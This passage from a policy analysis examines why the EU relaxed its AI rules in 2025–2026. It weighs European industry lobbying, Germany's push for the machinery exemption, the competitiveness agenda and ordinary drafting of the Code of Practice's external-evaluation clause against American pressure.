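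A shared wish for later deadlines is easy to explain without American influence. The similarities would be stronger evidence of that influence if they involved something unusual, such as an exemption that first appeared in an American company's paper, that no European company had requested, and that the Commission then copied almost word for word.

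## What did European companies and governments ask for?

European companies and governments asked the EU to relax both the high-risk rules and the frontier AI rules, and they got much of what they wanted on the high-risk rules. The AI omnibus also contains an unusually specific exemption for AI in machinery, and the campaign for it came mainly from Germany. European industry had asked the EU to change the start date and the threshold of the legal duties for frontier models, but both stayed the same.

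The companies and governments making these demands had different interests. Model developers such as Mistral must follow the rules for general-purpose models. Large industrial companies such as Siemens, SAP, Airbus and ASML mostly use AI or build it into products, so the high-risk rules matter more to them. Governments hear from both groups and vote in the Council.

| Date | Who | Demand | Result |
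| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early April 2025 | National digital associations | A simpler, lighter Code | Partly granted |
| By July 2025 | Polish government | Possible use of a law to "stop the clock" on parts of the Act | Granted for high-risk rules |
| 3 July 2025 | Chief executives | Two-year pause for high-risk systems and general-purpose models | 16 or 12 months for high-risk systems, none for models |
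| 15 July 2025 | German industry federation | Two-year delays, regulated products out of the Act, new systemic-risk thresholds | Shorter delays for high-risk systems, machinery exempted, thresholds unchanged |
| February 2026 | Ten governments | Clarity on the overlap with machinery law, realistic deadlines | Largely granted |
| April 2026 | German government | Industrial AI out of the Act | Granted for machinery only |

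### The associations and the Code

National technology associations, including Germany's Bitkom and France's Numeum, published an open letter about the third draft of the Code in early April 2025. Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden* reported 12 signatories, but a copy of the letter, European digital associations' *A Code of Practice that works for Europe* (2025), has 15. The associations called the draft "encouraging - but still insufficient" and asked for fewer reporting duties and more legal certainty for companies that modify other developers' models, but did not ask for a pause.

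Eight associations from Central and Eastern Europe, three of which also signed the letter, made more detailed demands in a paper dated 1 April. They asked the chairs to delete the provisions on independent external assessors and objected to giving outsiders access to non-public versions of models. They also argued that nobody can assess harmful manipulation at the model level, and that loss of control is generally considered a theoretical risk. The chairs kept both risks in the Code and conceded no more to these groups on external evaluation than they did to Microsoft.

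More than three weeks before the US Mission's letter became public, these European groups had complained that the draft went beyond the Act. The chairs were therefore even less likely to have learned anything new from the Mission's version of that complaint.

Bitkom (2025) welcomed the final Code as simpler and closer to the Act. It was glad that the safety rules now focused on results instead of prescribing methods, and that developers were largely free of responsibility for third-party datasets. But it complained that the chairs had tightened the duty to search for risks not specified in advance. Although a lobby group has reason to complain about any remaining duty, if Bitkom was right, at least one frontier duty became stricter.

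### The chief executives' pause letter

On 3 July 2025, a coalition of companies called the EU AI Champions Initiative published a letter asking Commission President Ursula von der Leyen for a two-year "clock-stop". The signatories wanted it to cover both the high-risk rules due in August 2026 and the duties for general-purpose models, which included the frontier AI rules and were due to start in less than a month.

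RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act* lists 50 organisations as signatories, and the initiative's own copy now has 58 names. The signatories include the heads of Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz, Philips, BNP Paribas and Carrefour. Arthur Mensch signed for Mistral, and Robin Rombach signed for Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image-generating models.

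*Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) lists Siemens as a signatory, but it was Siemens Energy, a separate company, that signed the letter. Neither Siemens nor SAP signed. According to Techzine's *CEOs of Siemens and SAP*, Siemens chief executive Roland Busch had refused to sign a letter calling for a delay because it didn't go far enough. Techzine associates that letter with Google and Meta, so he may have meant a different letter. Busch and SAP's Christian Klein wanted the EU to revise the AI Act itself, and they were at least as unhappy with the EU's data laws. Busch called the Data Act, which governs the sharing of business and consumer data, "toxic" for digital business models.

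The idea of a pause predated the letter. Its signatories welcomed "recent discussions" about postponing enforcement, and Commissioner Virkkunen had already said she would decide by the end of August whether a pause was necessary, RCR Wireless reported. The law firm Pinsent Masons (2025) describes Polish government proposals that included possible "stop the clock" legislation, which the EU had just used for its corporate sustainability rules. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, had warned that continuing the rollout while the rules were unclear could leave Europe behind. A group of founders and investors cited him when they asked on 1 July for a pause, according to MLex's *European CEOs call to pause EU AI Act* (2025).

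Verdict describes what appears to be the same founders' letter. The founders feared that unclear and inconsistently applied rules for general-purpose models would favor well-funded American companies. Some Europeans therefore wanted a delay for a reason that Google and Microsoft would probably not have given.

The Commission publicly refused a pause the day after the chief executives' letter appeared. Kroet reported that it had been discussing with governments whether to give companies until the end of 2025 to put the Code into practice. It eventually promised to be patient with signatories, and in November it proposed a delay for high-risk systems only. The chief executives had requested a two-year delay. The final law gave them 16 months for listed high-risk uses, 12 months for regulated products, and no delay for general-purpose models.

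European lobbying could well explain the delay to the high-risk rules, because large European employers and at least one government had asked for it before the Commission proposed it. But the technical standards were late, which gave the Commission its own reason for a delay, so the letter may only have made it easier to propose one it was already considering.

### The German industry federation's demands

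Twelve days after the pause letter, the German industry federation BDI sent the Commission a longer list of demands in *Simplifying the EU's Digital Rulebook* (2025). It asked for 24-month delays to both the high-risk rules and the duties for general-purpose models, and for the Act to stop covering products that already have their own EU safety laws.

BDI's main complaint was double regulation. The Act divides products that already have their own EU laws into two lists. Manufacturers of Section A products, such as machines, toys and medical devices, must meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly, as well as those in the product's own law. For Section B products, such as cars, the AI requirements apply only once the EU writes them into the product's own law. BDI wanted every product treated like those in Section B. It argued that these products pose some of the lowest risks to fundamental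 rights of any systems the Act covers, yet face some of its most extensive duties.

The argument for moving products to Section B is reasonable for a machine whose manufacturer already has to prove that it is safe. It is weaker if the product's own law doesn't cover problems specific to AI, such as poor training data, because the move could then remove a protection rather than a duplicate requirement.

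BDI also cited America's reduction of regulatory hurdles as a reason for Europe to do the same. In this case, American policy encouraged deregulation in Europe without a threat.

### How machinery got its exemption

Comments collected by the Council of the EU show that Germany submitted a position paper on 23 October 2025, four weeks before the Commission proposed the omnibus. Germany's demands on digital law went well beyond AI. heise online's *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules* reports that the German government also wanted to delete entire parts of the Data Act.

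In February 2026, ten countries, including Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland, asked the EU to clarify how the AI Act overlapped with machinery law and to set more realistic deadlines, according to Digital Watch's *EU faces renewed pressure to ease industrial AI rules*. Parliament went much further in its negotiating position, seeking to exempt all twelve product sectors in Section A from the Act's direct requirements and let the Commission add AI rules to the product laws later, as Caroli recounts.

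At the opening of the Hannover industrial fair on 19 April, Chancellor Friedrich Merz promised to work to free industrial AI from the Act's "corset" if possible. The president of ZVEI, the German electrical and digital industry association, had demanded exactly this (Rinke 2026, *Merz will industrielle KI aus EU-Richtlinien herausnehmen*). If European lobbying weakened the rules, we would expect governments to repeat their domestic industries' requests, as Merz did here.

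The next day, Busch told Bloomberg that Siemens would prioritize AI investment in the United States and China if the EU did not relax its rules, according to *Siemens veut lever les freins à l'IA industrielle en Europe*, an AFP report in Le Courrier du Vietnam. This threat was more explicit than anything in the published accounts of the US Mission's letter about the Code, because Busch named both a consequence and the change that would avoid it.

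Austria, Denmark, the Netherlands, Slovakia, Slovenia and Spain argued that Germany's plan would mean deregulation instead of simplification, and diplomats said four more countries agreed, according to tportal's *Njemačka želi ublažiti AI pravila u EU-u, deset država upozorava na deregulaciju*, which relays a Politico report. In its comments to the Council, Denmark had supported fixed new dates for the high-risk rules, so it was willing to accept a delay but not a broad exemption. Spain had joined the February appeal for clarity but opposed Germany's plan.

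In the critical phase of the negotiations, Merz lobbied other governments and the Commission directly, disregarding his Social Democratic coalition partners, Caroli writes. The Commission had firmly opposed the exemption but began to soften its position. The talks still failed over the exemption on 28 April, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026). Before the next round, industry's supporters won French and Italian backing for Germany's position, and on 7 May the negotiators agreed to exempt machinery, one of the twelve sectors.

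IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules* reports that where the two laws overlap, manufacturers will follow the Machinery Regulation instead of applying the AI Act directly, and the Commission can add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to that regulation. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* criticises the regulation for not yet having equivalent duties on data quality or cybersecurity, citing a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person. The Commission has until August 2028 to add the missing requirements, which is also when the high-risk rules start for other products. The exemption will therefore reduce safety most if the Commission misses that deadline or writes weaker requirements.

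Germany got an exemption for only one of the twelve sectors, machinery, but that was probably the sector that mattered most to Siemens, whose spokesman had argued that the Machinery Regulation was sufficient by itself. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Council, Parliament agree to water down AI Act* reproduces a report that the exemption followed calls from Siemens and ASML. The Dutch government had opposed the broader plan, so a large company like ASML could not count on its home government's support.

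European industry was also divided. TÜV-Verband, which represents Germany's product-testing organisations, said the exemption would produce more bureaucracy and delay industrial AI standards that Europe could have exported. Its members earn money from testing, so they may have wanted the Act to apply for financial reasons.

Accounts of Merz's personal lobbying are better evidence of German influence than the choice to exempt machinery. Suppose negotiators could exempt only one of the twelve sectors, and had a 60% chance of picking machinery if they wanted to satisfy Germany. If they had picked at random, the chance would be about 8%, so the choice would be about seven times as likely with German influence as without it. But machinery also had a better technical case than most sectors, because the EU had adopted a new machinery law in 2023. If that raised the chance without German influence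 to 30%, the choice would be only twice as likely with it.

American coercion is a poor explanation for the machinery exemption. None of the US threats in 2025 concerned AI in European machines, and the Commission, which negotiates with Washington on trade, resisted the exemption until late in the process. The Brussels Times' *EU agrees to water-down AI rules but bans deepfake nude apps* mentions Trump administration pressure as background but attributes the exemption to businesses, notably German ones.

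The campaign continued after winning the exemption. On 31 August 2026, trend's *Siemens-Chef warnt vor zu viel Regulierung bei KI* (2026) reported that Busch was still warning that regulation must not slow AI down.

### Why the thresholds stayed the same

BDI called the systemic-risk thresholds "arbitrary" and wanted the EU to replace them with a more flexible test of actual risk. The EU kept the 10^25 threshold, although the Commission could have raised it by delegated act, without the months of negotiation that the machinery exemption took.

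The most likely reason is that European industry didn't care enough about the thresholds. BDI gave them a short passage in a long paper, and Merz's campaign was about industrial AI. Few European companies train models large enough to reach the threshold, so raising it would mainly have helped their American suppliers.

BDI also had a reason to want strong duties for those suppliers. It asked the EU to avoid "an inappropriate shifting of responsibilities" from model developers to the companies that fine-tune and use their models. If a manufacturer builds an American model into its product, somebody has to find out what the model can do and how it fails, and the manufacturer would rather the developer did that work. On this point, European industrial companies and American developers wanted opposite things, which helps explain why the strong campaign against the high-risk rules did not target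 the frontier duties.

Political opposition may have contributed too. The Brussels Times reported that after the May agreement, the Greens in the European Parliament welcomed the protection of the rules for models like ChatGPT. That suggests they had thought those rules were at risk, though a minority party also has an interest in announcing a success.

### Mistral's two signatures

Mistral signed the pause letter and later the whole Code. Once the Commission had refused the pause, Mistral's legal duties would begin on 2 August 2025 whether it signed the Code or not, and signing gave it an easier way to show that it complied. Even a company that disliked the rules would probably have signed, so the signature is weak evidence of what Mistral wanted.

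Mensch could also have wanted a delay without thinking regulation was Europe's main problem. A developer may worry more about finding capital, computing power or customers and still prefer two more years before it has to report to a regulator.

The letter is better evidence of what Mistral wanted, and its request about general-purpose models failed. France and Germany had resisted binding rules for foundation models in 2023, but in the omnibus negotiations their governments came together over industrial AI. Mistral may have had more success with the Code, since the AI Office invited it to the developers' private workshops, but the American companies there could have made the same requests.

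### European signatures and American interests

General Catalyst, an American venture capital firm that has invested in Mistral, leads the coalition behind the pause letter, according to the firm's *Launching the ‘EU AI Champions Initiative’ to Unlock Europe’s Full Potential* (2025). It launched the coalition at the Paris summit in February 2025 with a call for simpler regulation, and coalition members met von der Leyen immediately afterward.

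General Catalyst doesn't necessarily want what Google or the White House wants, because it invests in European start-ups and profits if they grow, including at the expense of American competitors. Airbus and Mercedes-Benz also had their own reasons to sign the letter. Of the letter's requests, the pause in the rules for general-purpose models could have helped the largest American developers most, but the Commission rejected it. The delay the EU did grant benefited both American and European companies that sell high-risk systems, such as recruitment software.

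European and American lobbying are harder to separate for the Code. Bitkom, for example, has American technology companies as members. The Central and Eastern European associations asked the chairs to remove a measure that would have stopped search engines from penalising websites that refuse to let developers train AI on their content. That measure mattered most to developers with a large search engine, above all Google and Microsoft, although the Czech company Seznam has one too. The associations' objections to external assessors and non-public model versions also closely resemble those in the joint paper Google had filed in Germany five weeks earlier.

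The associations may have copied these arguments from their American members or reached them independently, since anyone comparing the draft with the Act could notice that Article 55 doesn't mention outside evaluators. An early version of the associations' paper with comments from Google or Microsoft would help show which happened. Without one, it would be a mistake to count the associations and the American developers as two independent sources of pressure on the chairs.

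## Was the EU already turning towards deregulation before Trump took office?

Yes, the EU was already turning towards deregulation. The Commission set a target for cutting companies' paperwork in March 2023, almost two years before Donald Trump returned to office, and widened it less than two months before his election. This programme, the competitiveness agenda, explains well why the EU wanted to relax some of its digital laws, but it explains the changes to the frontier AI rules much less well. Only one of the agenda's main documents, Mario Draghi's report of September 2024, criticised those rules, and the EU has kept the threshold he complained about.

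### What the agenda asked for

| Date | Document | Main request | Weaker duties for frontier models? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2023 | Commission paper on long-term competitiveness | 25% less reporting by companies | No |
| July 2024 | Von der Leyen's political guidelines | Simplification as a political priority | No |
| September 2024 | Draghi's report | Simpler technology laws with fewer overlaps | Criticised the compute threshold |
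| 17 September 2024 | Von der Leyen's letters to commissioners | Lower administrative costs in every policy area | No |
| 8 November 2024 | EU leaders' Budapest Declaration | A "simplification revolution" | No |
| 29 January 2025 | Competitiveness Compass | Omnibus laws to simplify existing rules | No |
| 16 September 2025 | Draghi's speech | A pause in the high-risk rules | No |

*2025 Commission work programme* (Anglmayer and Hahnkamper-Vandenbulcke, 2025) traces the agenda to the 2023 target, which the Commission meant to reach "without undermining the related policy objectives". A year later, EU lawmakers adopted the AI Act, which set new duties for frontier models. They evidently thought the EU could cut paperwork and add safety law at the same time, so the fact that the agenda began before Trump took office doesn't make it a likely cause of weaker safety rules.

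In July 2024 Commission President Ursula von der Leyen promised to "make speed, coherence and simplification key political priorities" in her second term. Draghi's report, which she had asked him to write (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2025), came out two months later. It therefore gave arguments and authority to a policy she had already announced, although Anglmayer and Hahnkamper-Vandenbulcke present her promise as a response to it. In letters that September, she told every incoming commissioner to reduce administrative burdens. The letters extended the 25% reduction target from reporting to all recurring administrative costs, and raised it to 35% for small and medium-sized companies.

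On AI, Draghi praised the aims of the AI Act and the GDPR but warned that their complexity and possible overlaps could hold back European industry, according to heise online's *Draghi competition report*. The Italian news agency ANSA (2024) thought he criticised these two laws most sharply. He mainly proposed simplifying the rules and removing overlaps, neither of which requires weaker duties for frontier models.

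Draghi also criticised the frontier rules directly. In a passage quoted by Tech Policy Press, he objected to laws that prescribe business practices in advance to prevent possible harm. His example was the AI Act's extra requirements for models above a set amount of training compute, "a threshold which some state-of-the-art models already exceed". Lawmakers wanted the threshold to cover the most capable models, so this is hardly a defect. Still, his broader objection applies to most of the frontier duties, including evaluation before release. A Commission official who wanted to weaken these duties could have cited Draghi two months before Trump's election.

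EU leaders issued the Budapest Declaration three days after Trump's election, but their main demands predated it. The Council of the European Union's *Draft Budapest Declaration on the New European Competitiveness Deal* (2024), dated 24 October, already includes a plan to "dramatically reduce administrative and reporting burdens" and a call to cut reporting by at least 25%. It promises support for AI companies and research but doesn't mention the AI Act. The phrase "simplification revolution", which China Daily (2024) quotes from the final version, is not in the October draft, so someone strengthened the language in the last two weeks.

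The Commission published the Competitiveness Compass, its plan for acting on Draghi's report, nine days after Trump's inauguration. As Anglmayer and Hahnkamper-Vandenbulcke summarize it, the Compass proposes "AI factories" to give Europe more computing power and does not mention lighter duties for developers.

Draghi's September 2025 speech came too late to show that the EU was turning towards deregulation before Trump took office. Euronews reported that he called the AI Act "a source of uncertainty" and wanted a pause while the EU assessed the drawbacks. *Draghi calls for pausing EU AI Act, 'radical simplification' of GDPR* (Bertuzzi, 2025) specifies that he meant only the high-risk rules. The Commission was already discussing a delay to those rules when Draghi spoke, so he added support to an existing idea. It proposed the delay two months later.

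### The withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive

On 11 February 2025, the day Vice President Vance criticised European regulation in Paris, the Commission announced plans to withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive. In *When Less Regulation Means More Complexity*, Nannini (2025) argues that the timing suggests "a deliberate recalibration" of EU policy towards American priorities. The decision is a useful test of that kind of argument because it is fairly well documented.

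The Commission had proposed the directive in September 2022 to help people sue over harm caused by AI. If a company's recruitment software rejected someone because of her ethnic background, she would struggle to prove what went wrong because only the company could examine the system. Under the directive, a court could have ordered the company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system if her claim was plausible. If the company refused, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care. In some cases the court would also have presumed that the company's fault led to the system's output, unless the company could show otherwise.

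| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 17 May 2024 | Most EU governments express major reservations about continuing, according to France |
| July 2024 | The Commission sends Parliament and the Council an updated proposal |
| 25 October 2024 | Hungary, which chairs the Council, offers a simpler text |
| 5 November 2024 | Trump wins the US election |
| 11 November 2024 | France, Italy and Denmark try to end the talks |
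| 20 January 2025 | Trump takes office |
| Early February 2025 | A draft of the Commission's work programme leaks, with the list of withdrawals unfinished |
| 11 February 2025 | The Commission adopts the programme and lists the directive for withdrawal |
| 16 July 2025 | The Commission approves the withdrawal |
| 6 October 2025 | The EU's Official Journal publishes it |

The last three dates come from the Council of the European Union's *Withdrawal of Commission proposals* (2025).

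Governments opposed the AI Liability Directive before Trump's election. In June 2024, Linklaters' *EU AI Liability Directive on hold* said the Council had limited enthusiasm for it and reported that Hungary, about to take over the presidency, thought the Council was unlikely to agree a position soon. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) collects comments from 14 governments, dated 17 October. France argued that its existing law could deal with harm from AI and asked the others not to resume negotiations. Czechia said it was hard to judge whether the rules were necessary without experience of such cases.

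Some governments opposed the directive because they thought it protected victims badly, not because they wanted less regulation. Belgium complained that it was too complicated for victims and gave them too little in return. It also wanted the directive to cover harm caused by people who follow an AI system's advice. These objections had little to do with competitiveness or American pressure.

France, Italy and Denmark tried to kill the proposed AI Liability Directive six days after the US election (Bertuzzi, 2024, *EU countries voice opposition to draft European AI Liability Directive*). But France had wanted to stop it since at least May, so the election can't explain its position.

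The Commission's official reason for the withdrawal was "no foreseeable agreement", according to IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*. This explanation was plausible but incomplete. In the Council of the European Union's *Presidency discussion paper on the AI Liability Directive proposal* (2024), Hungary had offered to delete many of the conditions that governments found confusing. Poland, which chaired the Council next, was interested in continuing, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page. Three weeks before the announcement, Axel Voss, Parliament's lead negotiator on the directive, had published a timetable running into 2026. The Commission had already waited more than two years and could have waited longer.

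LexisNexis' *EU to withdraw AI Liability Directive unless Parliament and Council commit* (2025) reports that the Commission added the AI Liability Directive to its withdrawal list "at the eleventh hour" in February, after pressure from Commissioner Virkkunen. Bertuzzi's *AI developers, users see EU's AI liability law dropped* (2025), written that evening, also says that Virkkunen had pushed strongly for withdrawal, while Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible for the directive, was not fully invested in defending it. The two accounts may share a source, since LexisNexis owns MLex, which published Bertuzzi's report.

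An earlier leak is consistent with a late decision. About a week before the adoption, EUobserver reported that the Commission had not yet completed the chapter on withdrawals. Agence Europe's *Work programme for 2025 focused on simplifying EU rules* describes a draft with 28 planned withdrawals, but doesn't say whether the directive was one of them.

EUobserver also reported that the Commission would present the programme to Parliament the following week. The date was therefore set before Vance spoke, and the announcement fell on the day of his speech by coincidence. The speech could have caused the directive's withdrawal only if the Commission had added the withdrawal to the programme within hours, which is very unlikely, especially as Vance had singled out other EU laws.

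A weaker version of the claim, that Virkkunen may have expected the new administration to attack European AI rules and decided to remove an easy target, is harder to dismiss. A last-minute addition fits that account better than a decision made in autumn would have. But she also had instructions from September to cut burdens, and several governments wanted to drop the stalled proposal. The new Commission had taken office in December, and its first work programme was a natural time to review inherited proposals. The new American administration took office less than two months after the Commission, so the timing fits both explanations.

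Virkkunen denied that American pressure was behind the decision and said the aim was to make Europe more competitive by cutting red tape, according to *Europe dials back AI rules and officials deny U.S. influence* (Gülen, 2025). We would expect her to deny American pressure whether or not it played a part. According to Euronews, she gave Parliament a more practical reason in April, that the EU should fully implement the AI Act before proposing new rules.

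Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) concludes that American opposition may have influenced the Commission, but the directive's future "did not look so bright before the summit". That seems about right, though the evidence for American influence is perhaps thinner than "may have influenced" suggests. The Council's opposition and Virkkunen's wish to simplify would probably have been enough to end the directive without American pressure.

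The withdrawal still reduced the protection that some lawmakers had expected. Nannini reports that Voss and Benifei wrote to the Commission in April 2025 to object, recalling that negotiators had left safeguards out of the Act on the promise that the directive would cover them. But the directive was not one of the frontier AI rules, and France had pointed out in its comments that the proposal didn't cover developers of models with systemic risk. Its withdrawal is therefore good evidence of how the Commission treated a stalled AI law in early 2025, but it does little to explain why the chairs softened the Code of Practice.

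### Was the agenda enough by itself?

The EU may already have been moving towards the deregulation in the AI omnibus before Trump took office. The Commission had a plan to cut rules before the US election. It also had numerical targets that didn't depend on anything in the AI Act, and similar cuts were under way in unrelated laws, such as those on sustainability and farming. All three are what we would expect if the omnibus came from the EU's competitiveness agenda, and they were the predictions that best distinguished this explanation from its rivals.

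The targets also gave officials a reason to keep looking for rules to cut. In February 2025 the Commission calculated that it needed to cut recurring administrative costs by €37.5 billion by the end of its term. It expected the first two omnibus packages, on sustainability and investment, to save about €6.3 billion a year, roughly a sixth of that. Under this pressure, officials could have proposed relaxing the high-risk rules under any American president, particularly once the technical standards were late.

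But a target for costs doesn't determine which rules the Commission cuts. The digital package planned in the February 2025 work programme mainly covered cybersecurity law, according to Anglmayer and Hahnkamper-Vandenbulcke, and they don't list the AI Act among the major simplification projects. The Commission added the Act within the next nine months, while European companies and governments were asking for a delay. The agenda probably made the Commission receptive to these requests, but the requests and the late standards better explain why it chose the high-risk rules.

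The deregulation agenda also gave officials little reason to cut the frontier rules. The rules apply to only a handful of companies, so abolishing them would contribute almost nothing to the €37.5 billion savings target. This helps to explain why the omnibus left them unchanged.

The agenda is harder to connect with the Code. The cost-cutting targets applied to commissioners, not to the chairs, although the AI Office supervised the chairs' work. A message in which the Commission's leadership asked the chairs to cut a particular duty for the sake of competitiveness would be strong evidence of a connection. A general appeal to support innovation would be much weaker evidence, because the chairs could have satisfied it in many ways or ignored it.

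Another objection is that companies helped to write the agenda, which would make it partly a product of lobbying and not a separate cause. One apparent piece of evidence is that the employers' federation BusinessEurope published its own "Budapest Declaration" on 28 June 2024, more than four months before the EU's leaders adopted theirs. Like the leaders' version, BusinessEurope's *Budapest Declaration* (2024) has "the new European competitiveness deal" in its subtitle.

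However, the leaders had used the phrase first. The Council of the European Union's *Presidency conclusions on the future of European competitiveness* (2024) recall that they called for such a deal in April 2024. BusinessEurope probably borrowed their words to make its demands sound familiar, as lobbyists often do. The shared title is therefore almost no evidence that BusinessEurope wrote the leaders' text.

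The way the Commission chose what to simplify is better evidence. Anglmayer and Hahnkamper-Vandenbulcke report that it selected the topics of its omnibus packages from suggestions by stakeholders and from Draghi's report. Stakeholders can include trade unions and campaign groups, but companies have the most obvious interest in suggesting burdens to remove. Companies therefore had an acknowledged way to steer a general programme towards particular laws, even if they didn't write the programme.

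If companies did shape the agenda's main targets, they did so in 2023 and 2024, while Joe Biden was president. That would strengthen the case that lobbying helped cause the omnibus, but not the case that the Trump administration coerced the EU. Draghi's criticism of the compute threshold is the passage worth investigating for the frontier rules. If a developer had sent his team the same criticism in similar words, that would be good evidence that a company had put it into the report, though the EU didn't act on the criticism.

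## How much softening came from ordinary drafting?

Ordinary drafting could explain much of the softening in the Code of Practice, including the largest cut to its clause on external evaluation. The chairs made that cut in December 2024, a month before Donald Trump took office, and had hinted at it in their first draft. But they were also responding to complaints from developers, so it is hard to separate ordinary drafting from the effects of lobbying. Late technical standards were a separate, practical cause of the delay to the high-risk rules.

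Ordinary drafting could have softened the code without unusual pressure from anyone. The chairs started with an ambitious text, asked hundreds of organisations to criticise it, and revised it three times. The Act limited what they could demand, and a voluntary code was useless unless companies signed it. The final text would therefore probably have been milder than the first under any American president. *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (2025), an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, says a code written "against" industry would have no legitimacy. It also points out that the AI Office could set the rules itself if no code was ready by 2 August 2025, so the chairs did not have to accept every demand.

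### The external evaluation clause in four versions

The table shows what each version would have required before a developer released a model.

| Version | Operative words | Main exceptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First draft, 14 November 2024 | "will ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" | None in the clause itself |
| Second draft, 19 December 2024 | "a subset of the systemic risks" | Risks the developer can assess itself and can show are no greater than those of existing models; no qualified assessor found |
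| Third draft, 11 March 2025 | "for all systemic risks identified" | Similarly safe or safely derived models; no qualified assessor found; no duty before 2 November 2025 |
| Final version, 10 July 2025 | "independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" | Similarly safe models; no qualified evaluator found |

The clause in the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) is less absolute than it looks, because the commitment above it applied only "as appropriate". The chairs also asked participants when outside assessment before release would be "counterproductive or unnecessary", and how the Code should allow for the "current immaturity of the industry" of evaluators. They were therefore considering exceptions before anyone had commented on the draft. Developers already had some influence by then, because the chairs had held a workshop with them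 before publishing the draft.

Five weeks later, the chairs added exceptions in the European Commission's second draft. A developer now needed outside assessors for a risk only if it lacked the expertise to assess the risk itself or couldn't show that its model added nothing to the risk from models already on the EU market. If it searched in good faith and found nobody qualified, it could rely on its own staff and explain why. The chairs wrote that some participants had wanted stricter rules and others a purely voluntary clause. Developers had told the chairs that there were too few evaluators and that the clause could turn into a system of pre-approval.

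CSIS considered this probably the draft's most notable change in industry's favour, and thought that outside assessment would now happen only in "residual" cases. That seems too pessimistic for the most important models. A new flagship model clearly more capable than anything on the market would have struggled to meet the first condition, so its developer would still have needed outside assessors. CSIS also reported that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed that third-party assessment should be mandatory, so not all American developers wanted the clause removed.

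In March 2025, seven weeks into Trump's term, the chairs extended the duty to get outside assessment to all the systemic risks a developer identified. Under the European Commission's third draft, a developer could skip this assessment only if its model was safely derived from another or similarly safe. The chairs also defined "similarly safe" much more tightly. A model qualified only if the developer foresaw no new way for it to cause systemic harm, and if it had no additional capabilities and scored no higher on the relevant benchmarks. A developer that found no assessor now had to treat the missing assessment as extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks were acceptable.

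The third draft loosened the rules on outside assessment in other ways. The chairs postponed the duty until November 2025 because participants still thought there were too few good evaluators. The draft also let developers turn down evaluators who wouldn't protect trade secrets, and it no longer required outside assessment solely because a developer lacked in-house expertise.

The last round of drafting also loosened some rules and tightened others. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025) has outsiders evaluate only the model, whereas the third draft also gave them the wider risk assessment. It also lets a developer ignore minor gains in capability when claiming that a model is similarly safe, as long as those gains don't materially increase the risk. But it drops the November start date, and the chairs' example of an adequate search for evaluators is now a public call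 of 20 business days instead of two weeks.

The rules on testing after release mostly became stricter. Under the first draft, developers would have enabled "meaningful independent testing" as appropriate. The third draft added access to versions of the model without some of its safeguards. The final text added access to the model's chains of thought, the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. But it also exempted similarly safe models.

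The clause narrowed sharply in December, widened in March and changed in both directions by July. The US Mission's letter of April 2025 can explain only the July changes. Anticipation of Trump's presidency could explain the December cut, which came six weeks after his election. But the first draft, which had the broadest clause, appeared nine days after the election. Drafters who wanted to placate Washington would also have had more reason to narrow the clause in March, a month after Vice President Vance's speech in Paris, but they widened it then.

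The March change also counts against the idea that the chairs steadily gave in to developers. The chance that they would widen the clause halfway through might be 15% if they were giving in and 40% if they were looking for a workable rule. The change is therefore between two and three times as likely under ordinary drafting.

### Where the drafts became stricter

The Code's first draft required developers to check once a year whether they were following their own safety frameworks and whether the frameworks were good enough. In December, the chairs changed this to every six months in the second draft, and developers complained. The chairs returned to 12 months in March, which gave developers what they had asked for but only restored the first draft's requirement.

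In March the chairs went further and removed the separate check on whether developers were following their frameworks, but they restored it in the final version. A developer must now record each time it failed to follow its framework and why, and make a plan if it may fail again. The chairs restored the check in the same round in which the Mission sent its letter and developers reportedly saw the text privately, so neither prevented them from making a frontier duty stricter.

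The second draft was also about twice as long as the first, according to CSIS. It would have required developers of general-purpose models to tell the authorities much more about their training data, including how they acquired the rights to it and which organisations managed the people who created and labelled it. They would also have had to describe how they dealt with child sexual abuse material, copyrighted works and personal data in it. For the most severe risks, developers of frontier models would have had to put roughly as much effort into drawing out a model's dangerous capabilities as into their leading non-safety research projects.

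The chairs softened the verbs, then changed them back. CSIS noticed that they had replaced "Signatories will" with the gentler "Signatories commit to" in most measures of the second draft. The chairs used "shall" for the safety measures in the third draft and returned to "will" in the final version.

The chairs had described the first draft as short on detail, so a longer and more demanding second draft was to be expected, as was some cutting afterwards. They could have added the six-monthly checks planning to give them up later, as negotiators sometimes do, but nothing they published suggests this.

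Some of the late cuts did weaken the rules. In March the chairs wanted developers to protect unreleased models to at least "SL3", a security level defined by the research organisation RAND. The final version lets developers set their own security goal, but that goal must cover insiders and outside attackers other than states. The Code also still lists the protections developers normally need.

### Did the Act force the chairs to soften the Code?

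Developers argued that the Code couldn't demand more than the Act. According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* (2025), the Code is meant to help developers meet existing duties "without creating new ones, extending existing ones, or imposing additional burdens". On a strict reading, compulsory outside testing would break that rule, because Article 55 doesn't require it.

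The Act refers to "internal or independent external testing", to be used "as appropriate", in Recital 114. Recitals are explanatory paragraphs before the articles that help officials and courts interpret a law but don't create duties on their own. Annex XI, on technical documentation, also requires developers to describe their internal or external adversarial testing where applicable, but it doesn't specify when outsiders must do it.

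Recital 114 makes more sense if internal testing is sometimes not appropriate, and a code of practice is then a natural place to list those cases. A developer could instead read the recital as leaving the choice to developers, but it would then add very little, because they can always hire outside testers. The chairs took the first view in December, when they defended their list of cases as consistent with their interpretation of the recital.

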